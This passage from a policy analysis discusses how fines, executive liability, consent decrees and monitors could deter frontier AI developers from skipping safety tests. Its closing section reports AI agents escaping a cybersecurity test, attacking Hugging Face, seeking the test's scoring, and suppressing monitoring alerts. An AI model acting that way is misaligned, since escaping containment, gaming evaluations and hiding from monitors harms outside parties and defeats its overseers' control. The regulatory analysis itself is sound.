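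Suppose that skipping the tests raises the chance of an accident costing other people $1 trillion from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Releasing the model early then adds $1 billion in expected harm and gains the developer $500 million. If the developer had to pay for any accident and could afford to, it would finish the tests. But if it has only $400 billion to lose, the extra risk has an expected cost to it of $400 million, so it releases the model early.

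A high valuation doesn't solve this, because much of a developer's value could vanish after a catastrophic accident, and victims might have to compete with other creditors for what remained. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, according to EconoTimes, nearly all for computing capacity, so those creditors could include its suppliers if it went bankrupt. A firm can also deliberately make itself harder to collect from, for example by borrowing against its assets or putting risky work in a subsidiary that owns little.

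Making liability depend on fault helps somewhat. The developer in the example would then pay nothing if it had completed the tests, so testing would save it the whole expected liability. That liability is a 2 in 1,000 chance of losing $400 billion, or $800 million, which exceeds the $500 million gain from skipping the tests, so the developer would run them. Shavell proves more generally that a firm with limited assets may take proper care under a fault rule when it wouldn't under strict liability. But if this developer had less than $250 billion to lose, it would still skip the tests.

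Shavell's other remedies fit AI less well. Mandatory liability insurance improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is, and an insurer may find an AI company's testing as hard to judge as a regulator does. It is also hard to imagine anyone insuring a trillion-dollar loss. A minimum asset requirement would shut out firms that could easily pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. A more promising option is to extend liability to others who have assets at stake and some control over the developer, such as a large corporate investor.

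A fine for a catastrophe also comes only afterward, and the executives who made the decision may have left long before the government collects it. Delay weakens fines even in ordinary cases. Scholz estimated that industrial companies discount the future by a factor of 0.8 a year. At that rate, a $1.5 billion fine three years away deters about as much as a $770 million fine today.

### Fining the risky act

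A regulator can avoid some of these problems by fining the developer for skipping the tests, whether or not an accident follows. Polinsky and Shavell explain that a fine for a dangerous act can be much smaller than a fine for the harm, because it only has to reflect the expected harm, which is $1 billion in the example. Dividing by the 25 percent chance of being caught gives a fine of $4 billion, or 8 percent of yearly revenue. This is more than the EU allows, but the developer could pay it.

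The expected harm is hard to estimate. If skipping the tests adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of disaster instead of 1 in 1,000, the right fine is $400 million, and if it adds 1 in 100, the right fine is $40 billion. Nobody can estimate the risk of an unprecedented accident accurately enough to choose between these numbers, and the developer's lawyers would raise this objection to any fine based on such an estimate.

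### Taking away the profit

If the harm is too uncertain to base a penalty on, the authority can order disgorgement, which makes a firm give up the profit from a violation. The sum grows with the company, so a legislature doesn't have to keep raising a cap as AI revenues rise.

Disgorgement alone deters too little. A developer that makes $500 million from a violation and has a one-in-four chance of having to return it expects to lose $125 million and keep $375 million. To remove the incentive, the authority would have to take the profit divided by the probability of a penalty (*g*/*p*), or $2 billion.

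The profit may also be hard to determine. A developer that is losing billions of dollars a quarter can argue that it made no profit from the early release, or that customers came for some other reason. A legislature could avoid much of this argument by basing the fine on the model's revenue during the violation, which is easier to measure and harder to hide. The fine might sometimes exceed what the developer gained, but this seems acceptable because the developer could have obeyed the rule by waiting.

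Some gains from a violation aren't financial. The US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos, which took away the product of the violation. If a developer gains a 90-day lead, the closest equivalent is to make it wait 90 days before its next release. Research on technology races suggests that the delay could matter more than the money.

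### Sanctions in a race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two teams racing to develop a powerful AI system. In each round a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves faster. Both teams earn some revenue along the way, and the winner gets a prize worth far more. A team that wins by skipping precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained.

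With unsafe development 1.5 times as fast, the model gives three cases:

| Chance of disaster if a team always skips precautions | Best for the two teams together | What teams tend to do without sanctions | Effect of sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Safe development | Develop safely | Little change |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Skip precautions | Less unsafe development |
| Below 33% | Fast development | Skip precautions | May hold back useful progress |

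The lower threshold is a loss of one third of the winnings to disasters, because two unsafe teams reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones and the pair benefits from speed until losses exceed that share. The upper threshold exceeds a third because a safe team that faces an unsafe one loses the prize entirely. Fear of that outcome pushes teams to skip precautions even when both would do better by being careful.

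In this model, the teams themselves impose the sanctions. A safe team can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge, but doing so also slows the safe team. When the risk is in the middle range, sanctions reduce unsafe development, and they can work even if they slow the safe team considerably. When the risk is below 33 percent, sanctions that slow the rival a lot and the safe team only a little also discourage risks that are worth taking in the model, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards for safe teams don't have this side effect, so Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high.

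The results stayed the same when unsafe teams could be caught and lose all their earnings from that round, a penalty similar to a fine. *To regulate or not* (2019), which introduced the race model, describes this kind of detection as a simple form of regulation. It seems that when the final prize is large enough, a team will give up a round's income to stay ahead, and only slowing it down changes its choice. Adding teams that copied their rival's last move didn't produce more safety either, although copying is the strategy that made cooperation worthwhile in Scholz's game.

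But in the model, a disaster only makes the reckless team lose its winnings, so the best outcome for the two teams isn't the same as the best outcome for society. If a disaster could also kill thousands of outsiders, safe development would be better for society at risks much lower than 33 percent, and the warning about over-regulation would apply to fewer cases.

Later work looked for sanctions with fewer side effects. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models teams that can promise each other to act safely and punish those that break the promise. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing only broken commitments greatly reduces unsafe behavior in the middle range without over-regulating at low risk. California's law is somewhat similar in that it fines developers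 that depart from their own safety frameworks, although it requires them to publish one.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar race on 338 people, who played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. Unsafe choices earned players more and moved them ahead faster but raised their own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Participants took about as many risks when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60. They were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so or if they were falling behind.

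This could give a regulator reason to doubt that doubling a large fine would do much, at least while rivals go unpunished for the same violation. The evidence is indirect, because a random setback isn't a fine, and a company with lawyers and a board may calculate more carefully than a volunteer in an experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for the effects of rivals and race position only after their planned hypotheses had failed. Still, the findings suggest that the regulator should act quickly against every developer that skips a test, so that others don't feel they have to do the same.

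### What happened after real fines

In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million for privacy violations, which included training ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy over the relevant period. At its September 2026 rate, OpenAI takes in €15 million of revenue worldwide in about three hours. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The authority got faster results in 2023, when it temporarily blocked ChatGPT and OpenAI added privacy controls within about a month.

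The European Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users, that its advertising database fell short of the law's requirements, and that it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The case took two years. X challenged the fine in court, and the US government called it an attack on American companies. Later in December, the State Department imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped create the law. An American AI developer knows that the Commission has to expect similar legal and political opposition if it fines the company.

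A fine can fail to change a firm's conduct when the firm has little to lose in the country that imposes it, as with Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. France's privacy regulator fined it €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million in 2023 because it hadn't complied. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024, complaining that earlier fines hadn't changed the company's conduct. Frontier developers have many more customers and offices in Europe, so they would find it much harder to ignore a fine.

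### Why a small fine may still be worth imposing

A $1 million fine is too small to change the financial incentives of a developer with $50 billion in revenue, but it can put an official finding on the record. Publicity about that finding can make a modest fine a much stronger deterrent, as it did for OSHA. The finding can also make the next violation more costly, as in Harrington's model and under the laws of New York and Illinois.

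Small fines are easier to impose, and the developer may prefer to pay quickly. If the developer contests the fine, the state could spend more on the lawsuit than it recovers, so a legislature should let the state claim its legal costs on top of the fine.

These benefits depend on how the case ends. If the developer pays without admitting anything and the authority publishes no findings, the public learns little. If the settlement also doesn't count as a first violation, the next fine has the same low maximum. An authority that wants to use small fines as a first step should therefore accept a smaller fine rather than settle without a finding.

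## Should sanctions fall on executives as well as on the firm?

A fine on a company falls mainly on its shareholders, and the executive who decided to break the rule may own very few of the shares. Suppose an early model release earns a developer $500 million but brings an expected fine of $600 million. The company loses $100 million on average, so it should wait. But the executive in charge owns 0.1 percent of the shares and gets a $5 million bonus for releasing on time. Her share of the company's loss is $100,000, so she comes out $4.9 million ahead.

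A fine on the company alone would change the executive's mind only if the expected fine exceeded $5.5 billion, eleven times what the company gained. With a one in four chance of a penalty, the actual fine would have to exceed $22 billion.

Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, described two further problems with corporate fines. First, the fine needed to deter a crime may be more than the company can pay. He called this the deterrence trap, and it resembles Shavell's judgment proof problem. Second, a very large fine also hurts people who had no part in the decision, such as workers who lose their jobs and creditors who go unpaid. Judges know this and may impose a smaller fine than deterrence requires.

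*No Soul to Damn* proposes an "equity fine", in which the company gives the state new shares instead of cash. The loss falls on existing shareholders, and the company keeps the money it needs to operate. This could suit an AI developer that is worth a great deal but short of cash. But it would have little effect on an executive who owns 0.1 percent of the shares.

Coffee concluded that the law must punish both the firm and the individual decision-maker. Punishing only the individual would leave the company with its profit and a reason to find another manager willing to take the risk.

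### What can go wrong

The company may be able to choose who takes the blame. In his fieldwork on drug companies, Braithwaite heard of a "vice president responsible for going to jail", an executive who accepted the legal risk and could expect a safer post after some years. An AI developer could likewise make its head of safety legally responsible for releases that only the chief executive can stop.

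Personal liability also encourages defensive paperwork. A manager who may have to show that she acted reasonably will commission legal reviews and collect signatures, some of which will do nothing for safety. Engineers may stop putting doubts in writing if their managers see each one as future evidence.

Personal sanctions may cause good managers to leave, and the careful ones may go first because they take the risk most seriously. Few people can run safety testing at a frontier developer, and most of them could find a research job with no legal exposure. Higher pay would keep some of them, but it would have little effect on those who are already rich.

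A company may pay an executive's penalty. Delaware law lets a company reimburse an officer's fine if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful, and insurance can sometimes cover more. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their staff or to insure against them. A company cannot serve an executive's prison sentence or industry ban, which is a strong reason to prefer those sanctions for the worst cases.

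### What the authority has to prove

| Legal form | What the authority must prove | Most severe penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine, in US food and drug law | The officer had the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct a violation, and did not | A year in prison for a first offense |
| False certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | The chief executive or finance chief certified a financial report knowing that it did not meet the law's requirements | 10 years in prison, or 20 if willful |
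| Duty of responsibility under the UK Senior Managers Regime | The firm broke a rule, the manager was responsible for that activity, and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach | Unlimited fine and an industry ban |

Chief Justice Burger (1975) gave the doctrine in the first row its modern form in *United States v. Park*. Park ran Acme Markets, a food chain that by Burger's account had about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. Inspectors had found rodents in one of its warehouses, and the Food and Drug Administration had written to Park about them. Park replied that he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. The jury convicted him anyway, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction, although the fine was only $250.

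Prosecutors did not have to prove that Park intended the violation, but an officer can avoid liability by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. Casebriefs' *United States v. Park* criticizes the jury instructions for omitting negligence and leaving jurors to work out what made Park "responsible." The penalties have since become more serious. In 2015 a judge sentenced two egg company executives, Austin and Peter DeCoster, to three months in prison each after a salmonella outbreak.

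Sarbanes-Oxley, passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, requires executives to certify their companies' accounts. A signature makes it harder for an executive to claim ignorance, but prosecutors still have to prove that the executive knew the accounts were false. The first chief executive tried under the law, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005 even though several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

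The British regime assigns responsibility to individual managers before anything goes wrong. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of duties. Banks and other larger firms must also keep a map showing how those duties fit together. A regulator investigating a failure can use these records to identify who was responsible.

Suppose legislators applied all three forms to AI safety frameworks. A developer's framework requires it to test, before release, whether a model gives help with biological weapons. The head of safety asks in writing for three more weeks to finish the test, but the chief executive releases the model at once and signs a public report saying the test is complete.

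Under the *Park* doctrine, the chief executive is exposed to liability because she could have delayed the release, while the head of safety can argue that he had no power to stop it. Under a certification law, prosecutors must show that she knew the test was unfinished, and his written request is their best evidence. A British-style regulator must first prove that the developer broke its own framework. If the framework's wording is unclear, as OpenAI said of its own in February's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the case may fail at that stage. If the regulator does prove a breach, the head of safety can cite his request as a reasonable step, but the chief executive has little evidence that she took one.

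The *Park* doctrine seems too harsh for frontier AI while experts still disagree about what counts as adequate testing. A legislature could combine certification, which works well for plain facts such as whether the firm ran a test, with the British test, which works better for judging whether someone took enough care.

### Bans and clawbacks

If the executive who gains $4.9 million from an early release has a one in four chance of being penalized, the penalty has to cost her almost $20 million to deter her. The same chance of losing her $5 million bonus costs her only $1.25 million on average. An industry ban could easily cost her more than $20 million because the field pays its leaders so well, and it also removes someone who has shown poor judgment.

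A ban requires a regulator or court that can enforce it. In 2023 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority banned Jes Staley, a former Barclays chief executive, from senior financial posts for misleading it about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. No American AI regulator approves executives, so a ban in the United States would need a new statute or a court order.

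Clawbacks are easier to administer, and American law already has two. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must return bonuses and profits from selling company shares for the year after the false report, even if the misconduct was someone else's. Newer stock exchange rules require listed companies to recover bonuses that executives would not have earned on the corrected figures, and forbid the companies from reimbursing the executives. Both apply only to incorrect accounts, so a listed AI developer would have to recover executives' pay after a large enough revenue error but not after a false safety report.

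### Evidence from Britain

The Senior Managers Regime grew out of the 2008 banking crisis and later scandals. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013) that senior bankers had sheltered behind an "accountability firewall", claiming ignorance or blaming collective decisions. The regime started with banks in March 2016 and covered most financial firms by the end of 2019. Under the original plan, managers at a failing bank would have had to prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulator before the regime began.

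The official reviews are favorable. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behavior. The FCA's 2019 review of banks found that senior managers understood their responsibilities better, but many firms struggled to explain what misconduct would look like in their own business. This suggests that some firms understood the regime's procedures better than the reasons for them.

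Firms' statements to their own regulator that its policy worked are weak evidence of a change in conduct. The rules covered every bank at once, so there was no similar group to compare them with, and banks were also adjusting to many other reforms at the time.

Regulators also appear to have fined only two senior managers under the new rules in the first seven years. One was Staley, who paid £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The other was Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB, a bank that locked many customers out of their accounts in 2018 when it moved them to a new computer system. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined Abarca £81,620 in 2023 after finding that he had not done enough to check that the main supplier was ready. TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines.

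The Abarca case is the closest parallel to frontier AI, because an executive let a complex system go live on assurances he should have tested. The case took five years, which would be far too slow for frontier AI.

The small number of cases could mean that managers now behave well or that they have little to fear, and the published evidence isn't enough to tell which. The Treasury still thinks the regime is worth keeping, but in 2025 it set out plans to halve the burden on firms, so the complaint about paperwork has some official support.

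### Technology companies

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has issued an order that still applies to an executive when he changes jobs. In 2020 a hacker stole data on about 2.5 million customers of Drizly, an alcohol delivery company. According to the FTC, Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, had known about security problems for two years. The order, announced in 2022, requires Rellas personally to set up a security program at any other business that collects data on more than 25,000 people if he becomes its majority owner, chief executive or a senior officer with security duties. Uber, which had bought Drizly, closed it in 2024, but the requirements for Rellas remained in force.

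FTC Commissioner Christine Wilson objected to naming Rellas because she thought the agency was deciding for companies what their chief executives should attend to. Her objection is somewhat persuasive for a large company, but less so for one whose chief executive personally decides when to release a model.

An order that binds an executive even after she changes companies would suit frontier AI, where senior people often leave one developer to start another. An executive who skipped required tests could keep working, but would have to build a proper testing program wherever she went next.

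China fined its largest ride-hailing company, DiDi, 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in 2022 for violating data laws. It also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Liu Qing, 1 million yuan (about $150,000) each. The company's fine was about 4,000 times the two personal fines combined. The personal fines probably did more to blame the two leaders publicly than to hurt them financially.

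China's amended Cybersecurity Law sets fines of 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) to 1 million yuan (about $140,000), depending on the consequences, for the people directly responsible for a company's failure to protect its network. Fines of this size could worry a middle manager but are too small to worry a billionaire founder.

### Anthropic's shareholders

Corporate fines are supposed to influence managers partly through shareholders, who lose money and can vote for new directors. At Anthropic, public shareholders will have almost no such power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock listing, a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

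Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the warning in Anthropic's filing that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Their votes matter mainly when most of the founders cannot agree, because the founders' share then follows the public vote. The arrangement ends only after fewer than three founders have been left at the company for 90 days.

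Anthropic's seven founders would bear little of a corporate fine. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5 percent of the company, so the founders together own roughly 10 percent. If a $1 billion fine cut the company's value by the same amount, they would lose about $100 million. Once they have given away the 80 percent of their equity that each has pledged, they would lose about $20 million.

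At Anthropic, the shareholders who pay most of a fine can't replace the people who caused it, which strengthens the case for personal duties. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could replace them through the directors it elects, and its trustees have less reason than ordinary investors to put profit first. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and regards the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. A regulator shouldn't have to rely on the trust to replace those responsible.

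A founder barred from office might still have a say in how the controlling share is voted, so the court's order would need to cover both the office and the vote.

### Who would answer for a safety framework?

The chief executive should answer for the decision to release a model, since nobody below that level can be sure of stopping it. The head of safety can answer for whether the tests were done properly and whether the results were reported accurately to the chief executive. The head of security can answer for protecting the model weights. If the board or a committee can overrule the chief executive, the responsibility map should name its members too.

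Fines under the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois fall on the developer, as do fines for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The EU's voluntary code of practice is closer to the British responsibilities map, because signatories commit to making senior executives responsible for managing systemic risks and assigning oversight and internal checks to others. The code sets no personal penalty for failing in these duties.

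The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would also penalize only the company, at up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill with the broadest duties, would require auditors to assess each year whether a developer has designated senior people to carry out its framework and given them enough authority to do so. The lead auditor would have to sign the results, but no executive of the developer would have to sign the framework or the report on a new model. Ordinary violations of the framework and reporting duties would bring fines only on the developer.

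The bill's criminal penalties for willfully violating an emergency order, by contrast, can fall on individuals. They include the 10-year maximum prison term and a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and they also apply to anyone who willfully directs, induces or procures a violation. A chief executive who told engineers to keep a suspended model running could be personally liable, and so could engineers who knowingly obeyed. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since the bill went to two House committees on July 23.

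The bill's threat of prison is more likely to matter to a founder than its $1 million fine. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, each founder's stake would be worth about $14 billion, and the fine would take less than 0.01% of it. But the criminal penalty applies only after the secretary of commerce has found an imminent catastrophic risk and someone has deliberately disobeyed. An executive who skips a required test when there has been no such finding faces no personal penalty under the bill. Congress could narrow this gap by making the chief executive certify, before each release, that the framework's tests were done and that the published results are accurate, with a fine or a temporary ban for a knowingly false statement.

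## What do consent decrees and court-appointed monitors add?

A consent decree sets requirements for a company's future conduct, usually for several years, and a judge can enforce them. A fine punishes a past violation but leaves the company to decide how it will behave afterward. American authorities have no AI license to attach conditions to, so a decree may be the closest substitute available.

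### From complaint to expiry

The process starts when an authority files a complaint that lists the alleged violations and the orders it wants. Often the two sides have already negotiated a proposed decree and file it the same day. The company usually admits no wrongdoing. It accepts duties that may go further than a judge would have imposed, and in exchange it avoids a trial and a verdict that other plaintiffs could use against it.

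A judge then reviews the decree. American judges generally ask whether it is fair, reasonable and in the public interest, but don't insist on the toughest terms the authority could have won. Once the judge signs, the company begins sending the authority regular reports. A monitor may check those reports by interviewing staff and reading internal documents. Monitors can usually recommend changes but not order them, so if the company refuses, the authority must take the dispute back to the judge.

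Either side can ask the judge to modify the decree, but a 1992 Supreme Court decision generally requires the side asking to show that the facts or the law have changed significantly. That should be easy in AI, where a testing rule could be out of date within a year.

If the company breaks the decree, the authority asks the judge to hold it in contempt. The authority needs clear evidence that the company disobeyed, but it doesn't have to prove the original violations or show that anyone was harmed. The judge can impose a fine that grows every day until the company complies. This works only if the order is specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a reasonable data security program, because the order didn't specify what would violate it. A decree that required an AI developer to have "adequate safeguards" could fail for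 the same reason.

A decree ends on a fixed date or once the company has complied for long enough, and the judge can extend it.

Three other instruments look similar but work differently:

| Instrument | Who makes it binding | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Consent decree | A judge, with the company's agreement | Contempt |
| Agency order | The agency, often with the company's agreement | Civil penalties, for which the agency may have to sue |
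| Contested injunction | A judge, after the authority proves its case | Contempt |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | Prosecutors and the company, by contract | Trial on a criminal charge that prosecutors had suspended |

Judges have the least control over deferred prosecution agreements. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeated in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) its earlier view that trial judges can't review the substance of these agreements. Only prosecutors can decide whether to act on a breach.

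### Facebook and Twitter

The FTC generally can't fine a company the first time it deceives customers. Instead, the FTC can put the company under an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. As in Harrington's model, the first violation carries no fine but brings harsher treatment later.

Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012. The FTC (2019) alleged that within four months Facebook removed a warning to users that apps their friends used could collect their data, but kept sharing the data. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue. The new 20-year order also requires Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify every quarter that Facebook is complying, and a false certification exposes him to personal penalties.

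This was a steep escalation, but it came more than six years after the violation began. At Scholz's discount factor of 0.8 a year, a $5 billion penalty that far in the future deters about as much as an immediate penalty of $1.1 billion. Facebook's shares rose on the day the figure leaked, so investors had apparently feared worse. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of breaking the new order too, and proposed to tighten it again. Meta fought the proposal in court.

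Twitter's first FTC order came in March 2011, after lapses let intruders into users' accounts. According to the Department of Justice's *Twitter Agrees with DOJ and FTC to Pay $150 Million Civil Penalty*, from May 2013 to September 2019 Twitter asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, and also used them to target advertising. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million, or about a dollar for each of the more than 140 million users affected. The FTC also banned it from profiting from the data. The penalty was only about 3 percent of Twitter's 2021 revenue, though the company had broken its promise for six years.

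In both cases the order made the second sanction much heavier, but it did little to speed up detection. Facebook's 2012 order required an outside assessor, and Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC. In 2017 PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were effective, more than a year after Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. The 2019 order therefore forbids the assessor to rely mainly on what managers say, and lets the FTC approve or remove the assessor.

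### Boeing

After Boeing broke its promise, it ended up with less supervision than prosecutors had first demanded.

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. They alleged that two employees had misled regulators about the 737 Max, a plane whose two crashes killed 346 people. Prosecutors suspended the charge for three years. In return, Jaeger reports, Boeing agreed to a $243.6 million penalty and more than $2.2 billion in compensation, most of it for airlines. The Justice Department didn't require a monitor because it thought the misconduct came from specific individuals and wasn't pervasive, PubKGroup explains.

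Two days before the three-year agreement expired, a panel blew off a 737 Max in flight. In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper program to prevent and detect fraud. It then offered Boeing a choice between a guilty plea and a trial, according to Fortune (2024). Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December 2024, partly because Boeing could veto the choice of monitor.

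In May 2025, prosecutors agreed to drop the case rather than propose a stronger monitor or go to trial. Claims Journal (2025) lists the terms: the same total penalty of $487.2 million, half of which Boeing had already paid, plus $444.5 million for victims' families and $455 million for Boeing's own compliance and safety programs. Boeing would choose and hire a compliance consultant in place of a monitor.

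O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he had no power to refuse. But he wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability." He called the department's worry about losing at trial "unserious" because Boeing had signed a confession in 2021 and had accepted that the government alone would decide whether the company had broken the agreement.

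Prosecutors therefore could easily have carried out their threat in court, but they chose not to. Part of the reason may be that Boeing is a major defense contractor and one of only two large makers of airliners. A frontier developer that the Pentagon relied on could hope for the same treatment. Public Citizen's *Soft on Corporate Crime* argues that such agreements don't prevent repeat offending, and that most companies that have avoided prosecution despite several criminal cases are large multinationals. But large companies also have more employees who might break the law, so that pattern doesn't prove leniency caused the later offenses.

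### Do monitors work?

The company nearly always pays for its monitor. In federal criminal settlements, the company usually nominates three candidates and the Justice Department picks one. Ford and Hess (2009) describe this as a choice between competence and credibility. Someone who knows the industry well may have friends there or hope to work there later.

A monitor's influence depends on what happens to a company that ignores the advice. Daily Journal's *The Secret Life of Corporate Monitors* describes how Dan Ray, a monitor, toured companies' overseas plants with up to four accountants and lawyers and spoke to everyone from the chairman to junior sales staff. Ray thought the companies cooperated because they could face a criminal trial if they didn't satisfy him.

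The best available study is Gallo, Lynch and Tomy's *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (2023), which examined companies that had settled criminal cases without a conviction. Violations were 18 to 25 percent lower while a monitor was on site, but returned to about their earlier level after the monitor left. Boeing may be an example, since Ford and Hess list it among companies that had a monitor, and the 737 Max crashes came years later.

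The result is hard to interpret because prosecutors don't choose companies for monitoring at random. Gallo and colleagues found that monitors tend to go to companies with more severe violations, and less often to companies that reported themselves or have more independent directors. A company caught at its worst may improve anyway, which would make the monitor look more effective than it was. But if monitored companies are the hardest to reform, the comparison could understate the monitor's effect. A monitor may also uncover violations that would otherwise stay hidden.

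The effect fades after the monitor leaves, which suggests that it didn't come from lasting reforms such as new directors. But the threat of prosecution often ends at about the same time, so companies may have been behaving better because of that threat, with the monitor adding little.

For AI, a monitor could be useful even if its effect ends when the monitor leaves. A state worried about the next three years of AI development could appoint a monitor for all three, though it should not expect the company's culture to have changed by the end.

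Federal policy on monitors has changed repeatedly. The first Trump administration used them less because of the burden on companies, and the Justice Department returned to them in 2021. In May 2025 its criminal division narrowed their use again. Prosecutors must now consider whether another regulator already supervises the company and whether the benefits justify the cost, and the division caps monitors' hourly fees. It also ended some existing monitorships early. A company that settles with federal prosecutors can therefore hope that the next administration will end its monitorship early too. A civil decree is harder to change because a judge has to approve it, and the 2025 policy doesn't apply to cases brought by states.

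### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents were involved over roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face thought they were looking for the test answers, while METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

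California already had a negotiated agreement with OpenAI. In October 2025, the state let the company restructure in exchange for concessions that it said would ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). After the attack, Attorney General Rob Bonta moved up the enforcement pyramid, serving a subpoena on September 30 and suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

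Because SB 53 provides only for a fine, Bonta sued under two older California laws that let a judge order changes. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans deceptive business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models in secure conditions under constant watch, while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta also accuses it of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, redacted messages and information already public.

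The second theory is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on an internet-connected computer.

The deception claim seeks a sanction for misleading statements. The nuisance claim works more like a precaution, because a judge can order a company to end a danger even if it never lied about it. OpenAI can answer the nuisance claim by showing that the danger is over. It says it has built more isolated test environments, tightened limits on internet access and added monitoring. But Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cites a more recent problem. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

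California is asking the court to order the defendants to stop the unlawful practices, remove the danger, pay restitution and surrender any profits from the violations. Those profits may be hard to identify, because OpenAI was testing the models and not yet selling them. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. If each misleading message to a customer counted, the total could be far larger. A California court fined Johnson & Johnson $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at only $1,250 per violation, and an appeals court later reduced the penalty to $302 million.

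OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta defended the suit in his November 22 newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety". By early December, neither side had announced a settlement, and no ruling had been reported.

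### What a decree for a frontier developer could require

If California and OpenAI settle, the decree should contain duties that a judge can check. For example, before any test in which agents could attack outside computers, an independent engineer would have to confirm that the agents couldn't reach the internet. The developer would tell the monitor about every loss of control within 24 hours, even harmless ones, and the chief executive would certify each quarter that the list was complete.

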